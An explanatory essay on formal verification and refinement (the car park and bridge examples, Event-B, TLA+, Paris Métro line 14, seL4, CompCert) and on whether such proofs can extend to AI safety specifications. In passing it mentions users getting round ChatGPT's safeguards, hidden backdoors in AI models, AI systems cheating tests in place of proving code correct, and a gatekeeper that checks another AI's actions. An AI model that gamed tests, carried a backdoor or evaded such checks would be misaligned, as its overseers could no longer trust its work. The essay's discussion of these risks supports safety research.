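# Verification methods that preserve safety properties through software development, and whether they extend to AI specifications

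## Specifications, proofs and development steps

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as a precise statement requires. In one branch, engineers start from a small abstract model, prove that it is safe, and turn it into a running program in a series of steps. They prove that each step preserves the properties already established, so the properties proved of the first model also hold for the final program. Since 2024, some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI systems need mathematical guarantees too. They would have to prove statements about trained neural networks, probabilities, physical surroundings and harm to people, whereas the methods for ordinary software were developed for much simpler statements.

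### A small program and its proof

The gate controller for a car park with 300 places keeps one whole number, n, which starts at 0. When a car arrives and n is below 300, the gate opens and n goes up by one. When a car leaves and n is above 0, n goes down by one. The operator wants there never to be more than 300 cars inside. Stated precisely, this requirement is a *specification*, a statement of what a system must or must not do. English can be ambiguous, for example about whether a car halfway through the gate counts as inside, so engineers use a *specification language*, a formal language with defined syntax and meaning. In this example, the formula is n ≤ 300, and it must hold at every moment.

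One run of the controller produces a *trace*, the sequence of states it passes through: 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Cars can come and go forever, so there are infinitely many traces and nobody can inspect them all. The usual way round this is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every reachable state. For the gate, 0 ≤ n ≤ 300 is one, and three short formulas establish it:

- at the start, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 300;
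- on arrival, if 0 ≤ n ≤ 300 and n < 300, then 0 ≤ n + 1 ≤ 300;
- on departure, if 0 ≤ n ≤ 300 and n > 0, then 0 ≤ n − 1 ≤ 300.

Each of these is a *proof obligation*, a formula that someone must prove before the work counts as correct. Once proved, the first formula shows that the condition holds at the start of every trace, and the other two show that every possible next event preserves it. By induction, the condition holds throughout every trace.

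This arithmetic can be done by hand, but real programs can generate thousands of obligations, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Engineers therefore leave the checking to a *theorem prover*, a program such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean that checks every step of a formal proof. A person, a search program or a language model may look for the proof, and none of them has to be reliable, because the theorem prover rejects wrong proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to the much easier task of confirming that it is a needle. They estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

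The checker itself belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. The trusted base also includes the computer that runs the checker and the translation of the program into formulas. Other members are easier to overlook, such as the assumptions that n matches the number of cars in the car park and that the specification sets the right limit. A theorem prover cannot detect when either assumption is false. If the sensor misses a van that follows closely behind another, the car park can overfill while n stays within its bounds. If the fire regulations allow only 250 cars, the specification is wrong even though the proof is correct.

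### Three ways to gain confidence in a program

Suppose the programmer stores n in a single byte, which holds only the numbers 0 to 255. When the 256th car drives in, the count wraps round to 0. Because n can never reach 300, the gate opens for everyone. The proof above was about whole numbers, so it does not apply to this machine. A test with 200 cars would not reveal the error.

Testing AI models has the same weakness on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers can find examples of harmful behaviour, but failing to find any does not guarantee that there is none. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. Testing can still yield useful estimates. If a driverless car covers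 a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may well become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

A more demanding method is to finish the program and then prove it correct. This used to take experts years, so it was rare. The effort required is now falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof about compiled code would have caught the one-byte counter, since it covers the instructions that actually run. But it covers only that version, so someone has to produce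 a new proof whenever a maintainer edits the library or compiles it with different settings. That may be tolerable for small libraries if AI reduces the work enough.

Safe-by-design development produces the proof along with the program. A *development step* is any change that turns one version of a system into the next, such as adding detail, compiling or, for a neural network, retraining or compressing. The engineer proves the property once, for the simplest version, and then proves that each step preserves it. Suppose the next version of the gate stores the number of free places, f, and opens when f > 0. The link between the versions is f = 300 − n. For arrivals, the engineer proves two things. First, if f > 0 then n < 300, so the new gate opens only when the old one would have. Second, once the car is in, f − 1 = 300 − (n + 1), so the link still holds. Departures work the same way. The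 engineer does not need to prove the limit of 300 again, because the new gate can do nothing that the old one could not. This relation between versions is called *refinement*, and its laws let engineers chain many steps together.

Storing the count in one byte is also a development step. The proof obligation for arrivals would require 255 + 1 to equal 256, which is false in byte arithmetic, so the proof fails and the engineer can find the error before the system handles any cars.

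### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest statement of the demand for proofs about AI systems is a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The seventeen researchers come from machine learning and formal methods and include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification, and they argue that AI systems that are at least as critical should face standards at least as strict. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

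The proposal has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies evidence that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. The world model is necessary because, without one, an engineer in the car park example can prove facts about the number n and the gate but not about cars.

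On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system is one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce, under the following conditions:

- the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle;
- the verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation;
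- the world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible errs on the side of including too much.

An appendix formalises this. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π determines the system's next action from its past observations and actions. A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. Returning a set rather than a single distribution lets the modeller represent ignorance. For example, the modeller can allow people to behave in any of a range of ways and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed safe system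 is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. If ψ is the probability that nobody comes to harm, for example, the permissible set might be everything above 0.999999.

Such specifications can express much more than n ≤ 300. Dalrymple and colleagues allow counterfactual questions (would this person have come to harm if the system had done nothing?), bounds on probabilities, and *hyperproperties*, which are properties of a system's whole set of traces rather than of individual traces.

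The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the world model, and their paper includes a simple calculation of how much. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the specification covers n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be good enough. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans only in a world that permits accurate models. The first reply seems stronger, because a model that is good enough for an AI to plan with may not be one that people can audit. Their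 paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

The definition describes one system at one time. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI. If a developer retrains it, the policy π becomes a different one, π′, and the old value V(π, m) does not apply to π′. They expect costs to fall over time because the same specifications and verification methods can serve for successive systems. Reusing them would save much work, but the verifier would still have to establish each result anew, whereas a refinement proof carries the old result over to the new system.

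### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, took up these ideas in 2024 with David Dalrymple as programme director. The Next Web (2024), covering the launch that April, described the programme's centrepiece as a "gatekeeper", a system that would use world models and proofs to check what another AI proposed to do. ARIA planned to demonstrate it in one domain by the end of the programme, perhaps electricity grid balancing or supply chains. ARIA (2024) divided the £59 million programme into three technical areas: mathematical scaffolding, machine learning and applications. Its first funding call was worth £3.5 million.

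The machine-learning strand was dropped first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities that a specialist team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive without one, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. He wanted tools that would lead AI systems to write code with a proof checked by a trusted kernel (the small core of a theorem prover), rather than code that only passes tests. Such a checker is harder for an AI to cheat than tests are, because the AI must prove its code correct for all cases.

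ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA said it did so because events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The original plan depended largely on that hypothesis, because a gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without one.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became technical advisor. In the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved £18 million from machine learning to proof tooling and made cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. She judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI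 agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

In practice, the nearer goal is now to prove properties of the software and hardware that AI helps to build, more than of an AI's actions in the world. The larger ambition is still part of the work on tooling, where Ammann wants a common foundation for models with continuous, random and neural parts. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects the trusted base to shrink towards the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

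### Frontier models and the question of versions

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model and the software around it in much the same way. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, held in Singapore in April 2025. The contributors thought that formal verification could apply to AI-written code, to the scaffolding around a model and to measures that contain it. They also thought that the models and methods of the time could not provide "strong assurance" about the behaviour of frontier systems themselves.

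*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026; lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev) repeats that verdict unchanged and adds that current methods are not "common or practical for frontier AI systems". It omits a statement from the 2025 edition that formal verification gives a 100 per cent guarantee under stated assumptions. The statement was true, but for a frontier model most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions.

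Developers also change frontier models frequently by retraining, fine-tuning and compressing them. ARIA's 2024 call for mathematical foundations partly covered this by including "version control", meaning incremental updates to world models, specifications, neural systems and proofs. Determining which facts proven about one version remain true of the next is harder than recording the versions.

S ⊨ φ means that system S satisfies specification φ. When engineers have proved S ⊨ φ and a development step turns S into S′, they need a relation between S′ and S that guarantees S′ ⊨ φ for every φ their specification language can express, and that takes less work to establish than a new proof. For the car park and simple limits on its state, refinement is such a relation, and it can be proved with a few lines of arithmetic for each event. A richer language can distinguish more systems, so fewer changes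 preserve all the properties it can express. If it could distinguish any two systems, the only safe step would be to change nothing. The question for AI is therefore what relation between versions of a system preserves the properties expressible in a language rich enough to describe networks, probabilities, surroundings and harm, and how to prove that the relation holds.

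## Stepwise refinement from abstract model to program

In the car park, the equation f = 300 − n linked the new gate to the old one, and simple arithmetic showed that the new gate could do only what the old one could. Larger systems follow the same pattern, but they have many more variables and their steps do not match one to one, so they need a general definition of a correct implementation.

### Implementation as inclusion of traces

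Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, base the definition on what an outside observer can see. A concrete system C implements an abstract system A if every visible trace of C is also a visible trace of A:

Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A)

Every trace of a correct program must also be a trace of the abstract model, but the program need not produce all of the model's traces, because the model may leave choices open. For example, a model of a lift might allow it to go either up or down when two people call at once. A program that always goes up first implements this model correctly, but one that opens the doors between floors does not, because no trace of the model contains that event.

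The definition ignores internal variables, so a program may store a queue in an array even if the model describes it as a list. It also ignores *stuttering*, meaning steps in which nothing visible changes. For example, a clock that shows hours and minutes takes 59 steps between changes of the hour, but to someone who can see only the hour, it behaves like a clock without minutes. If stuttering counted, adding detail to a model would almost never produce a refinement.

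There are usually infinitely many traces, so engineers compare states instead. A *simulation relation* J links concrete states to abstract ones in such a way that:

- J links every starting state of C to some starting state of A;
- linked states look the same from outside;
- if J links w to v, and C can step from w to w′, then J also links w′ either to v itself or to some state v′ that A can reach from v in one step.

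For any trace w₀, w₁, w₂, … of C, the condition on starting states guarantees an abstract state v₀ linked to w₀. The condition on steps then guarantees v₁, v₂ and so on for as long as the trace continues. These states form a trace of A that looks the same from outside. Engineers can therefore prove that one infinite set of traces lies inside another by checking one transition at a time.

### Abrial's bridge

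The computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial built two development methods on stepwise refinement. B is for software, and Event-B, which grew out of it, is for whole systems, including their surroundings. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) lists rail, aerospace and medical devices among the uses of Event-B. Researchers have also tried it on vehicles with learned controllers. An Event-B model, called a machine, has variables, an invariant and a set of events. Each event has a *guard*, the condition under which it can happen, and an action that changes the variables.

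Abrial's teaching example, *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, concerns a narrow bridge between the mainland and an island. Cars can cross in only one direction at a time, and at most d cars may be on the bridge and island together. The finished system has traffic lights and sensors, but the first model leaves out the lights, the sensors and the bridge itself. Its only variable is n, the number of cars off the mainland. A car leaving the mainland adds 1 to n, and a car returning subtracts 1.

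Abrial first writes these events without guards and lets the proofs fail. Proving that a departure preserves the limit would require deriving n + 1 ≤ d from n ≤ d, which is impossible. The missing assumption, n < d, becomes the event's guard. In the same way, n > 0 becomes the guard for returning. Abrial then tries to prove that the system never gets stuck, so n < d or n > 0 must always hold. When n = d, this requires d > 0, which the model had not stated, because no car could ever move with a limit of zero.

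The next model brings in the bridge. It replaces n with a, the number of cars on the bridge heading for the island, b, the number on the island, and c, the number on the bridge heading back. The old and new variables satisfy n = a + b + c, and the one-way rule says that a = 0 or c = 0. There are now four events:

| Event | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A car leaves the mainland | a + b < d and c = 0 | a goes up by 1 |
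| A car reaches the island | a > 0 | a goes down by 1, b goes up by 1 |
| A car leaves the island | b > 0 and a = 0 | b goes down by 1, c goes up by 1 |
| A car reaches the mainland | c > 0 | c goes down by 1 |

### Event-B's proof obligations

Let v stand for the abstract variables and w for the concrete ones, with primes for their values after an event. I(v) is the abstract invariant. J(v, w) contains the concrete invariants, including the *gluing invariant* that links the two sets of variables, here n = a + b + c. An abstract event has guard G(v) and an action S(v, v′), a formula that relates the values before and after. Its concrete version has guard H(w) and action T(w, w′). The main obligations are then:

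- invariant preservation: I(v) ∧ G(v) ∧ S(v, v′) ⇒ I(v′)
- guard strengthening: I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ⇒ G(v)
- simulation of the action: I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ∧ T(w, w′) ⇒ ∃v′ (S(v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′))

Invariant preservation concerns only the abstract model. Guard strengthening ensures that the concrete event can happen only when the abstract one could. The last formula is the simulation relation's condition on steps, which requires that the abstract action can match whatever the concrete action does and preserve the link between the two models.

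The Rodin Handbook's *Refinement* chapter explains that existence proofs are often hard, so engineers supply a *witness*, a formula that specifies which abstract value to use. The Rodin tool can then check separately that the abstract action permits this value and that the gluing invariant still holds. Hoang (2013), in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, adds a feasibility obligation, I(v) ∧ G(v) ⇒ ∃v′ S(v, v′), so that an enabled event always has a possible outcome. Without it, an engineer could write an action that no values satisfy, and invariant preservation would hold only because the event never produces a result.

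Suppose d = 3, with one car on its way to the island, one on the island and none coming back, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The refined guard for leaving the mainland holds, because a + b = 2 is below 3 and c = 0. The gluing invariant gives n = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is also below 3, so the abstract guard holds too. When another car leaves the mainland, a becomes 2 and a + b + c = 3. The abstract event also raises n from 2 to 3, so the gluing invariant still holds. The next car has to wait, because a + b is now 3.

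In general, if c = 0, then n = a + b, so a + b < d implies n < d. The action adds 1 to a, giving (a + 1) + b + c = n + 1, and leaves c at 0, so the one-way rule still holds. If an engineer forgot the condition c = 0, guard strengthening would fail. For example, with d = 3, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, a + b is 1, but three cars are beyond the mainland. The controller would admit a fourth car and send it head-on towards the two coming back.

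The events at the island end have no counterpart in the first model, so Event-B treats them as refinements of *skip*, an event that does nothing. The engineer must show that they leave n unchanged, which is true because each moves one car from one group to another. They must also preserve the other concrete invariants, including the one-way rule. A car can reach the island only when a > 0, so the rule already gives c = 0, and the event does not change c. A car leaving the island raises c, but the guard a = 0 keeps the rule true. The new events must also not repeat forever while no car crosses at the mainland end. Abrial rules this out with a *variant*, a whole number that every new event reduces, in this case 2a + b. A car reaching the island changes it to 2(a − 1) + (b + 1), and a car leaving changes it to 2a + (b − 1), so it falls by 1 each time. With a = 1 and b = 1, at most three such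 moves can happen before a car enters or leaves the mainland.

Even so, a controller that kept every car off the bridge would satisfy all the obligations described so far, because its guards would always be false and a false assumption implies anything. A further obligation rules this out by requiring that whenever some abstract event can happen, some concrete event can too. For example, if there are no cars on the bridge or the island, then a + b = 0, which is less than d because d > 0, so a car can leave the mainland. Abrial notes that this obligation is optional, since some systems are supposed to stop.

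A further refinement adds the traffic lights, because drivers cannot count the cars on an island. The guard for leaving the mainland becomes "the mainland light is green", and a new invariant says that green implies a + b < d and c = 0. Guard strengthening follows from this invariant. But if the event only adds 1 to a, it breaks the invariant when the car takes the last place. For example, with d = 3, a = 1 and b = 1, the car brings a + b to 3 while the light is still green. This mistake is easy to make in a program, but here it produces a formula that cannot be proved. To correct it, the event must also turn the light red when the car takes the last place.

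Tools generate these formulas from the model and prove many of them automatically. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) does this for models written in Python and verified five of Abrial's small algorithms, including binary search. It could not handle the models for sorting and for reversing an array, because they use set operations it does not support.

### Three laws that make refinement usable

A development may need dozens of steps, so it matters how their proofs combine. Refinement obeys three laws:

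- **It chains.** If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, because inclusion of traces is transitive.
- **Refining a part refines the whole.** If a program contains a component S, and T refines S, then the program with T in place of S refines the original. Mathematicians call this monotonicity.
- **It preserves trace properties.** If every trace of A satisfies a property, and every trace of C is also a trace of A, then every trace of C satisfies it.

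In the bridge example, the limit n ≤ d carries over through the gluing invariant as a + b + c ≤ d, so it doesn't need to be proved again for the later models. The preservation law covers only properties that can be checked on a single trace, which excludes hyperproperties such as secrecy. Monotonicity can also fail when concurrent components share variables, because a refined component may change a variable at a point that another component's proof did not allow for.

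The *refinement calculus*, which Ralph-Johan Back began in the late 1970s and Carroll Morgan developed further in the 1980s, provides these laws for sequential programs. It treats specifications and programs as statements in a single language. "Set k to a position where x occurs in the array" is such a statement, although no computer can execute it directly. The developer replaces it piece by piece until only executable code remains.

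The definition uses *weakest preconditions*. For a statement S and a desired result Q, wp(S, Q) is the condition on the starting state that is just strong enough to ensure that S finishes with Q true. For example, wp(x := x + 1, x ≤ 10) is x ≤ 9. T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if

wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(T, Q) for every Q.

S ⊑ T means that T is certain to achieve every result that S is certain to achieve. Refinement is transitive because implication is. For monotonicity, suppose that S ⊑ T and that the same statement U follows each. For any result Q, wp(S; U, Q) = wp(S, wp(U, Q)). Because S ⊑ T applies to every result, including wp(U, Q), this condition implies wp(T, wp(U, Q)), which equals wp(T; U, Q). The preserved properties all have the form "if the program starts in a state satisfying P, it finishes in a state satisfying Q."

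In practice, developers apply ready-made rules with side conditions. In *Towards AI-assisted Correctness-by-Construction Software Development*, Kodetzki, Bordis and colleagues work through a search for a value x in an array A. The precondition is that x occurs in A, and the postcondition is that A[k] = x. The composition rule splits the task in two, with the intermediate condition that k is the last position. The assignment rule turns the first half into code that sets k to that position. The repetition rule turns the second half into a loop that reduces k by 1 while A[k] ≠ x. Its side conditions require an invariant, here that x does not occur after position k, and a variant, here k itself. When the loop ends, A[k] = x, which is the postcondition. The loop cannot go past the start of the array, because x occurs in the array but not in the positions already searched.

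Ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues (2025), in *X-by-Construction Meets AI*, describe the ideal as a process after which testing serves to validate the method rather than to find bugs. Practice still falls short of this ideal. Kodetzki and colleagues report that, in a 2020 user study, their tool, CorC, took less verification effort than proving finished code. But developers had built only about 80 methods with it, too few to train a model to choose refinement rules. They suggest that AI tools could propose rules and invariants instead.

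### What five methods write down and prove

B and Event-B belong to a family of formal methods that includes Z, VDM and TLA+. Z came out of Oxford in the late 1970s, and VDM out of IBM's Vienna laboratory earlier that decade. TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for concurrent and distributed systems. These methods differ mainly in their notation and in how close their proofs get to code.

| Method | What engineers write | What they prove about one model | What they prove about a development step |
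|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Schemas describing a state, its invariant and operations on it | A valid starting state exists; each operation applies where intended | The concrete operation works wherever the abstract one does, and gives only results that the abstract one allows |
| VDM | A state with an invariant; operations with preconditions and postconditions | Every permitted input has a permitted result | The same as in Z, using a function from concrete to abstract states; every abstract state also needs a concrete counterpart |
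| B | Software modules with an invariant and operations, down to a simple programming language | Every operation preserves the invariant | Each refined operation does only what the abstract one allows, down to code that a tool translates into a language such as Ada |
| Event-B | Contexts for fixed facts; machines with guarded events | Invariant preservation, feasibility and, optionally, freedom from deadlock | Guard strengthening, simulation of the action and a variant for new events |
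| TLA+ | One formula for the starting states, the permitted steps and what must eventually happen | The formula implies the invariant | The concrete formula implies the abstract one |

Refinement can weaken a precondition in Z, VDM and B but can only strengthen a guard in Event-B, which can confuse people who move between methods. A precondition defines when a caller may use an operation, and the specification guarantees nothing outside it. A square-root routine that accepts only positive numbers can therefore be refined into one that also accepts zero. A guard determines when an event can happen at all, so weakening the guard on the bridge would let cars on when the island is full.

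TLA+ expresses refinement most directly. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, write a clock that shows only the hour, hr, as

(hr = 12) ∧ □[hr′ = if hr = 12 then 1 else hr + 1]⟨hr⟩

The first part of the formula gives the starting state. The box means "at every step", and the subscript permits steps that leave hr unchanged. This formula allows the clock to stop, so an engineer who wants it to keep running adds a liveness condition, which requires something to happen eventually. Since systems and properties are both formulas about traces, "C refines A" means C ⇒ A. To prove it, the engineer writes each internal variable of A as an expression in the variables of C, then checks that C implies A's starting condition, its condition on every step and its liveness condition.

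### When a refinement mapping exists

A set of expressions of this kind is a *refinement mapping*, a simulation relation in which each concrete state determines exactly one abstract state. If a mapping exists, C implements A. But C may correctly implement A without having a refinement mapping to it. Abadi and Lamport identify three causes.

The abstract model may store more information than the program. Lamport and Merz give the example of a system that reads numbers and displays their running average. A version that stores the whole list behaves identically to one that stores only the count and the sum. But a count of 2 and a sum of 1 could come from 3 and −2 or from 0 and 1, so no function can recover the list from them. The engineer therefore adds a *history variable* to the second version that records the inputs and does not affect anything else. A simulation relation can also work without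 a history variable, by linking a single concrete state to every list with the right count and sum.

The abstract model may also make a choice earlier than the program does. Suppose the model chooses ten numbers and then displays them one by one, while the program chooses each number as it displays it. An observer cannot tell them apart. But after the first display, the model's state already contains the other nine numbers, which the program's state does not determine. Matching one transition at a time therefore fails, even with a relation in place of a function. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding a *prophecy variable*, which guesses the future choices, and discarding any trace in which a guess turns out wrong.

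Finally, the abstract model may take more steps than the program, as when the model counts single seconds and the program counts ten at a time. An extra variable then adds stuttering steps to the program.

All of these are *auxiliary variables*, which an engineer adds for the sake of the proof without changing the visible behaviour. Abadi and Lamport published their main theorem in a journal in 1991. If C implements A, one can always obtain a refinement mapping by adding history and prophecy variables to C, provided that three conditions hold:

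- C is *machine closed*: its liveness requirements do not rule out any finite run that its transition rules allow;
- A has *finite invisible nondeterminism*: any finite stretch of visible behaviour is compatible with only finitely many choices of A's internal states;
- A is *internally continuous*: if A forbids a complete trace, one can tell from the trace's visible part and some finite portion of the whole.

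Engineers can always meet these conditions for safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, by writing the specifications in a suitable form. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a comparable result holds for liveness properties in general.

The theorem guarantees that the auxiliary variables exist, but finding them can be hard. Lamport and Merz concede that the original prophecy variables were hard to define even in simple examples, and that they never managed to define them for realistic ones. Their newer kind predicts only which of several listed actions will come next. In one example, a system either processes an input or cancels it, and the variable holds the value "do" or "undo" to predict which. They find this version workable for realistic systems.

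### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

The best-known industrial use of B is the software that has driven the trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro since 1998. Engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. A post to the System Safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports 27,800 proof obligations, or about one for every three lines of Ada. Automatic provers handled most of them, but people had to guide 8.1 per cent, roughly 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months.

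The figure is low for a driverless railway, but it includes only the time spent on interactive proof, not the work of writing the models and finding the invariants. According to the same post, the engineers verified only the safety-critical functions. The refinement proof also did not cover the translation into Ada, the Ada compiler or the computers on the trains.

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project as a success for B, and advocates of the method say that nobody found a bug in the software after the proof was complete. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an official of the operator, RATP, who called the software "almost perfect the first time", and adds that it is still in service after the line's recent extension. CLEARSY sells the B tool, and nobody built the same system without B for comparison. Still, more than 25 years in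 service is much stronger evidence than a laboratory example. According to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (2017), RATP's next step was to apply proof to the safety of the whole railway system, which depends on more than correct software.

### Wrong models and late changes

Refinement preserves mistakes in the first model as well as its safety properties. Abrial's model limits the number of vehicles to d but does not include their weight. If the bridge can carry only ten tonnes, a controller that correctly enforces the limit may still let three lorries destroy it, and no proof will fail because no proof obligation involves weight. Failed proofs did expose the missing condition d > 0, but only because Abrial thought to ask whether the system could get stuck. The model also assumes that no driver passes a red light, and his chapter states that the controller's correctness is not guaranteed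 if its surroundings break such assumptions.

Farrell and colleagues say that knowing which properties to specify is one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. For an aircraft engine controller, their industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English, which became 42 when turned into precise statements. The additional 28 came from talking to the experts and studying the test cases, so they were details the engineers needed but had not written down as requirements.

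Changing requirements late can require engineers to redo many models and proofs, though some changes take little work. Adding the assumption d > 0 left every earlier proof valid, because a conclusion that follows from some assumptions still follows when more are added. Changing the lights at the lowest level affects only the last step and its proofs. But if the engineers learn about the ten-tonne limit after they have added the lights and sensors, n has to become a weight instead of a count, which makes both the equation n = a + b + c and the condition for a green light wrong. They then have to revise every model below the first and redo every proof that depended on the count.

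## Kernels and compilers proved down to machine code

The proofs for line 14 of the Paris Métro did not cover the compiler, so the operator had to trust that the machine code did the same as the source program. Two projects published in 2009 removed much of the need for this kind of trust. An Australian team proved an operating-system kernel correct down to its C code, and later down to machine code. In France, Xavier Leroy led the proof of a C compiler, which ensures that properties of a source program also hold for the compiled one.

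### The seL4 kernel in three versions

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the proof of a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They worked with three versions of it in the theorem prover Isabelle:

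- The *abstract specification* describes what each system call does, in 4,900 lines.
- The *executable specification* adds data structures and algorithms, in 13,000 lines. A tool generated it from a working prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The *C implementation* is the kernel itself, which the team wrote by hand for speed. A tool translates it into Isabelle, using an exact mathematical meaning for the subset of C that the team allowed.

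Each version makes a choice that the one above it left open. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

If M_A, M_E and M_C are the three versions as state machines, the two main theorems are that M_E refines M_A and that M_C refines M_E. Refinement is transitive, so M_C also refines M_A. The team proved both theorems with simulation relations, one transition at a time, as in the bridge example. The transitions include the steps of user programs, which can change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorems hold whatever those programs do, even if an attacker wrote them. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes,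 every system call finishes, and no malformed argument or buffer overflow can subvert the kernel.

The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement. One invariant is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, even one that seems unrelated to it.

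The proofs also exposed many errors. Before the second refinement began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the C code. That refinement proof found another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for 0. The first refinement had already exposed the deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on user input.

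### From C to the binary

In 2009 the seL4 proof still assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's start-up code, cache management, and the hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the start-up code at 1,200 lines, which leaves 7,500 lines of verified C.

The compiler, GCC, was the largest of these items, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Heiser (2026) also points out that C is ambiguous, so GCC may give a program a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof, even where GCC has no bug.

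*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed the compiler from the trusted base. A tool converts both the C code and the finished binary into a common form, and automatic solvers then prove that the binary does only what the C code allows. This method, *translation validation*, checks one output of a compiler and leaves the compiler itself unproved. The tool has to run again whenever someone recompiles the kernel, but it needs little human help. Because the proof relies on external solvers, Isabelle has not checked it from end to end as a single theorem. The assembly code, start-up code, caches and hardware remained unproved.

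### CompCert's preservation theorem

Leroy's approach was to prove the compiler correct once, for all programs. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy wrote most of CompCert in the theorem prover Rocq, then called Coq.

S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B. A behaviour consists of the trace of inputs and outputs and the way the run ends: the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array. For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B, the theorem is:

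if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong, then C ⇓ B.

The theorem rules out a compiler that silently produces wrong code. Comp may also return an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would still satisfy the theorem.

Refinement requires S to allow everything that C does. The theorem guarantees only that C can do what S does, so C might also do other things. Leroy rules this out using the fact that the machine code is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. If S never goes wrong and B is one of its behaviours, then C ⇓ B by the theorem. B is therefore C's only behaviour, so S allows everything that C does.

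Leroy chose this direction because it is easier to prove. A compiler might turn x = a + b × c into a multiplication followed by an addition. A proof that starts from the source only has to compare the states after both instructions have run, whereas one that starts from the machine code also has to account for the state after the multiplication, which corresponds to no state of the source program. Leroy calls the source-to-target argument a forward simulation, but the seL4 team uses the same name for matching each concrete step with an abstract one.

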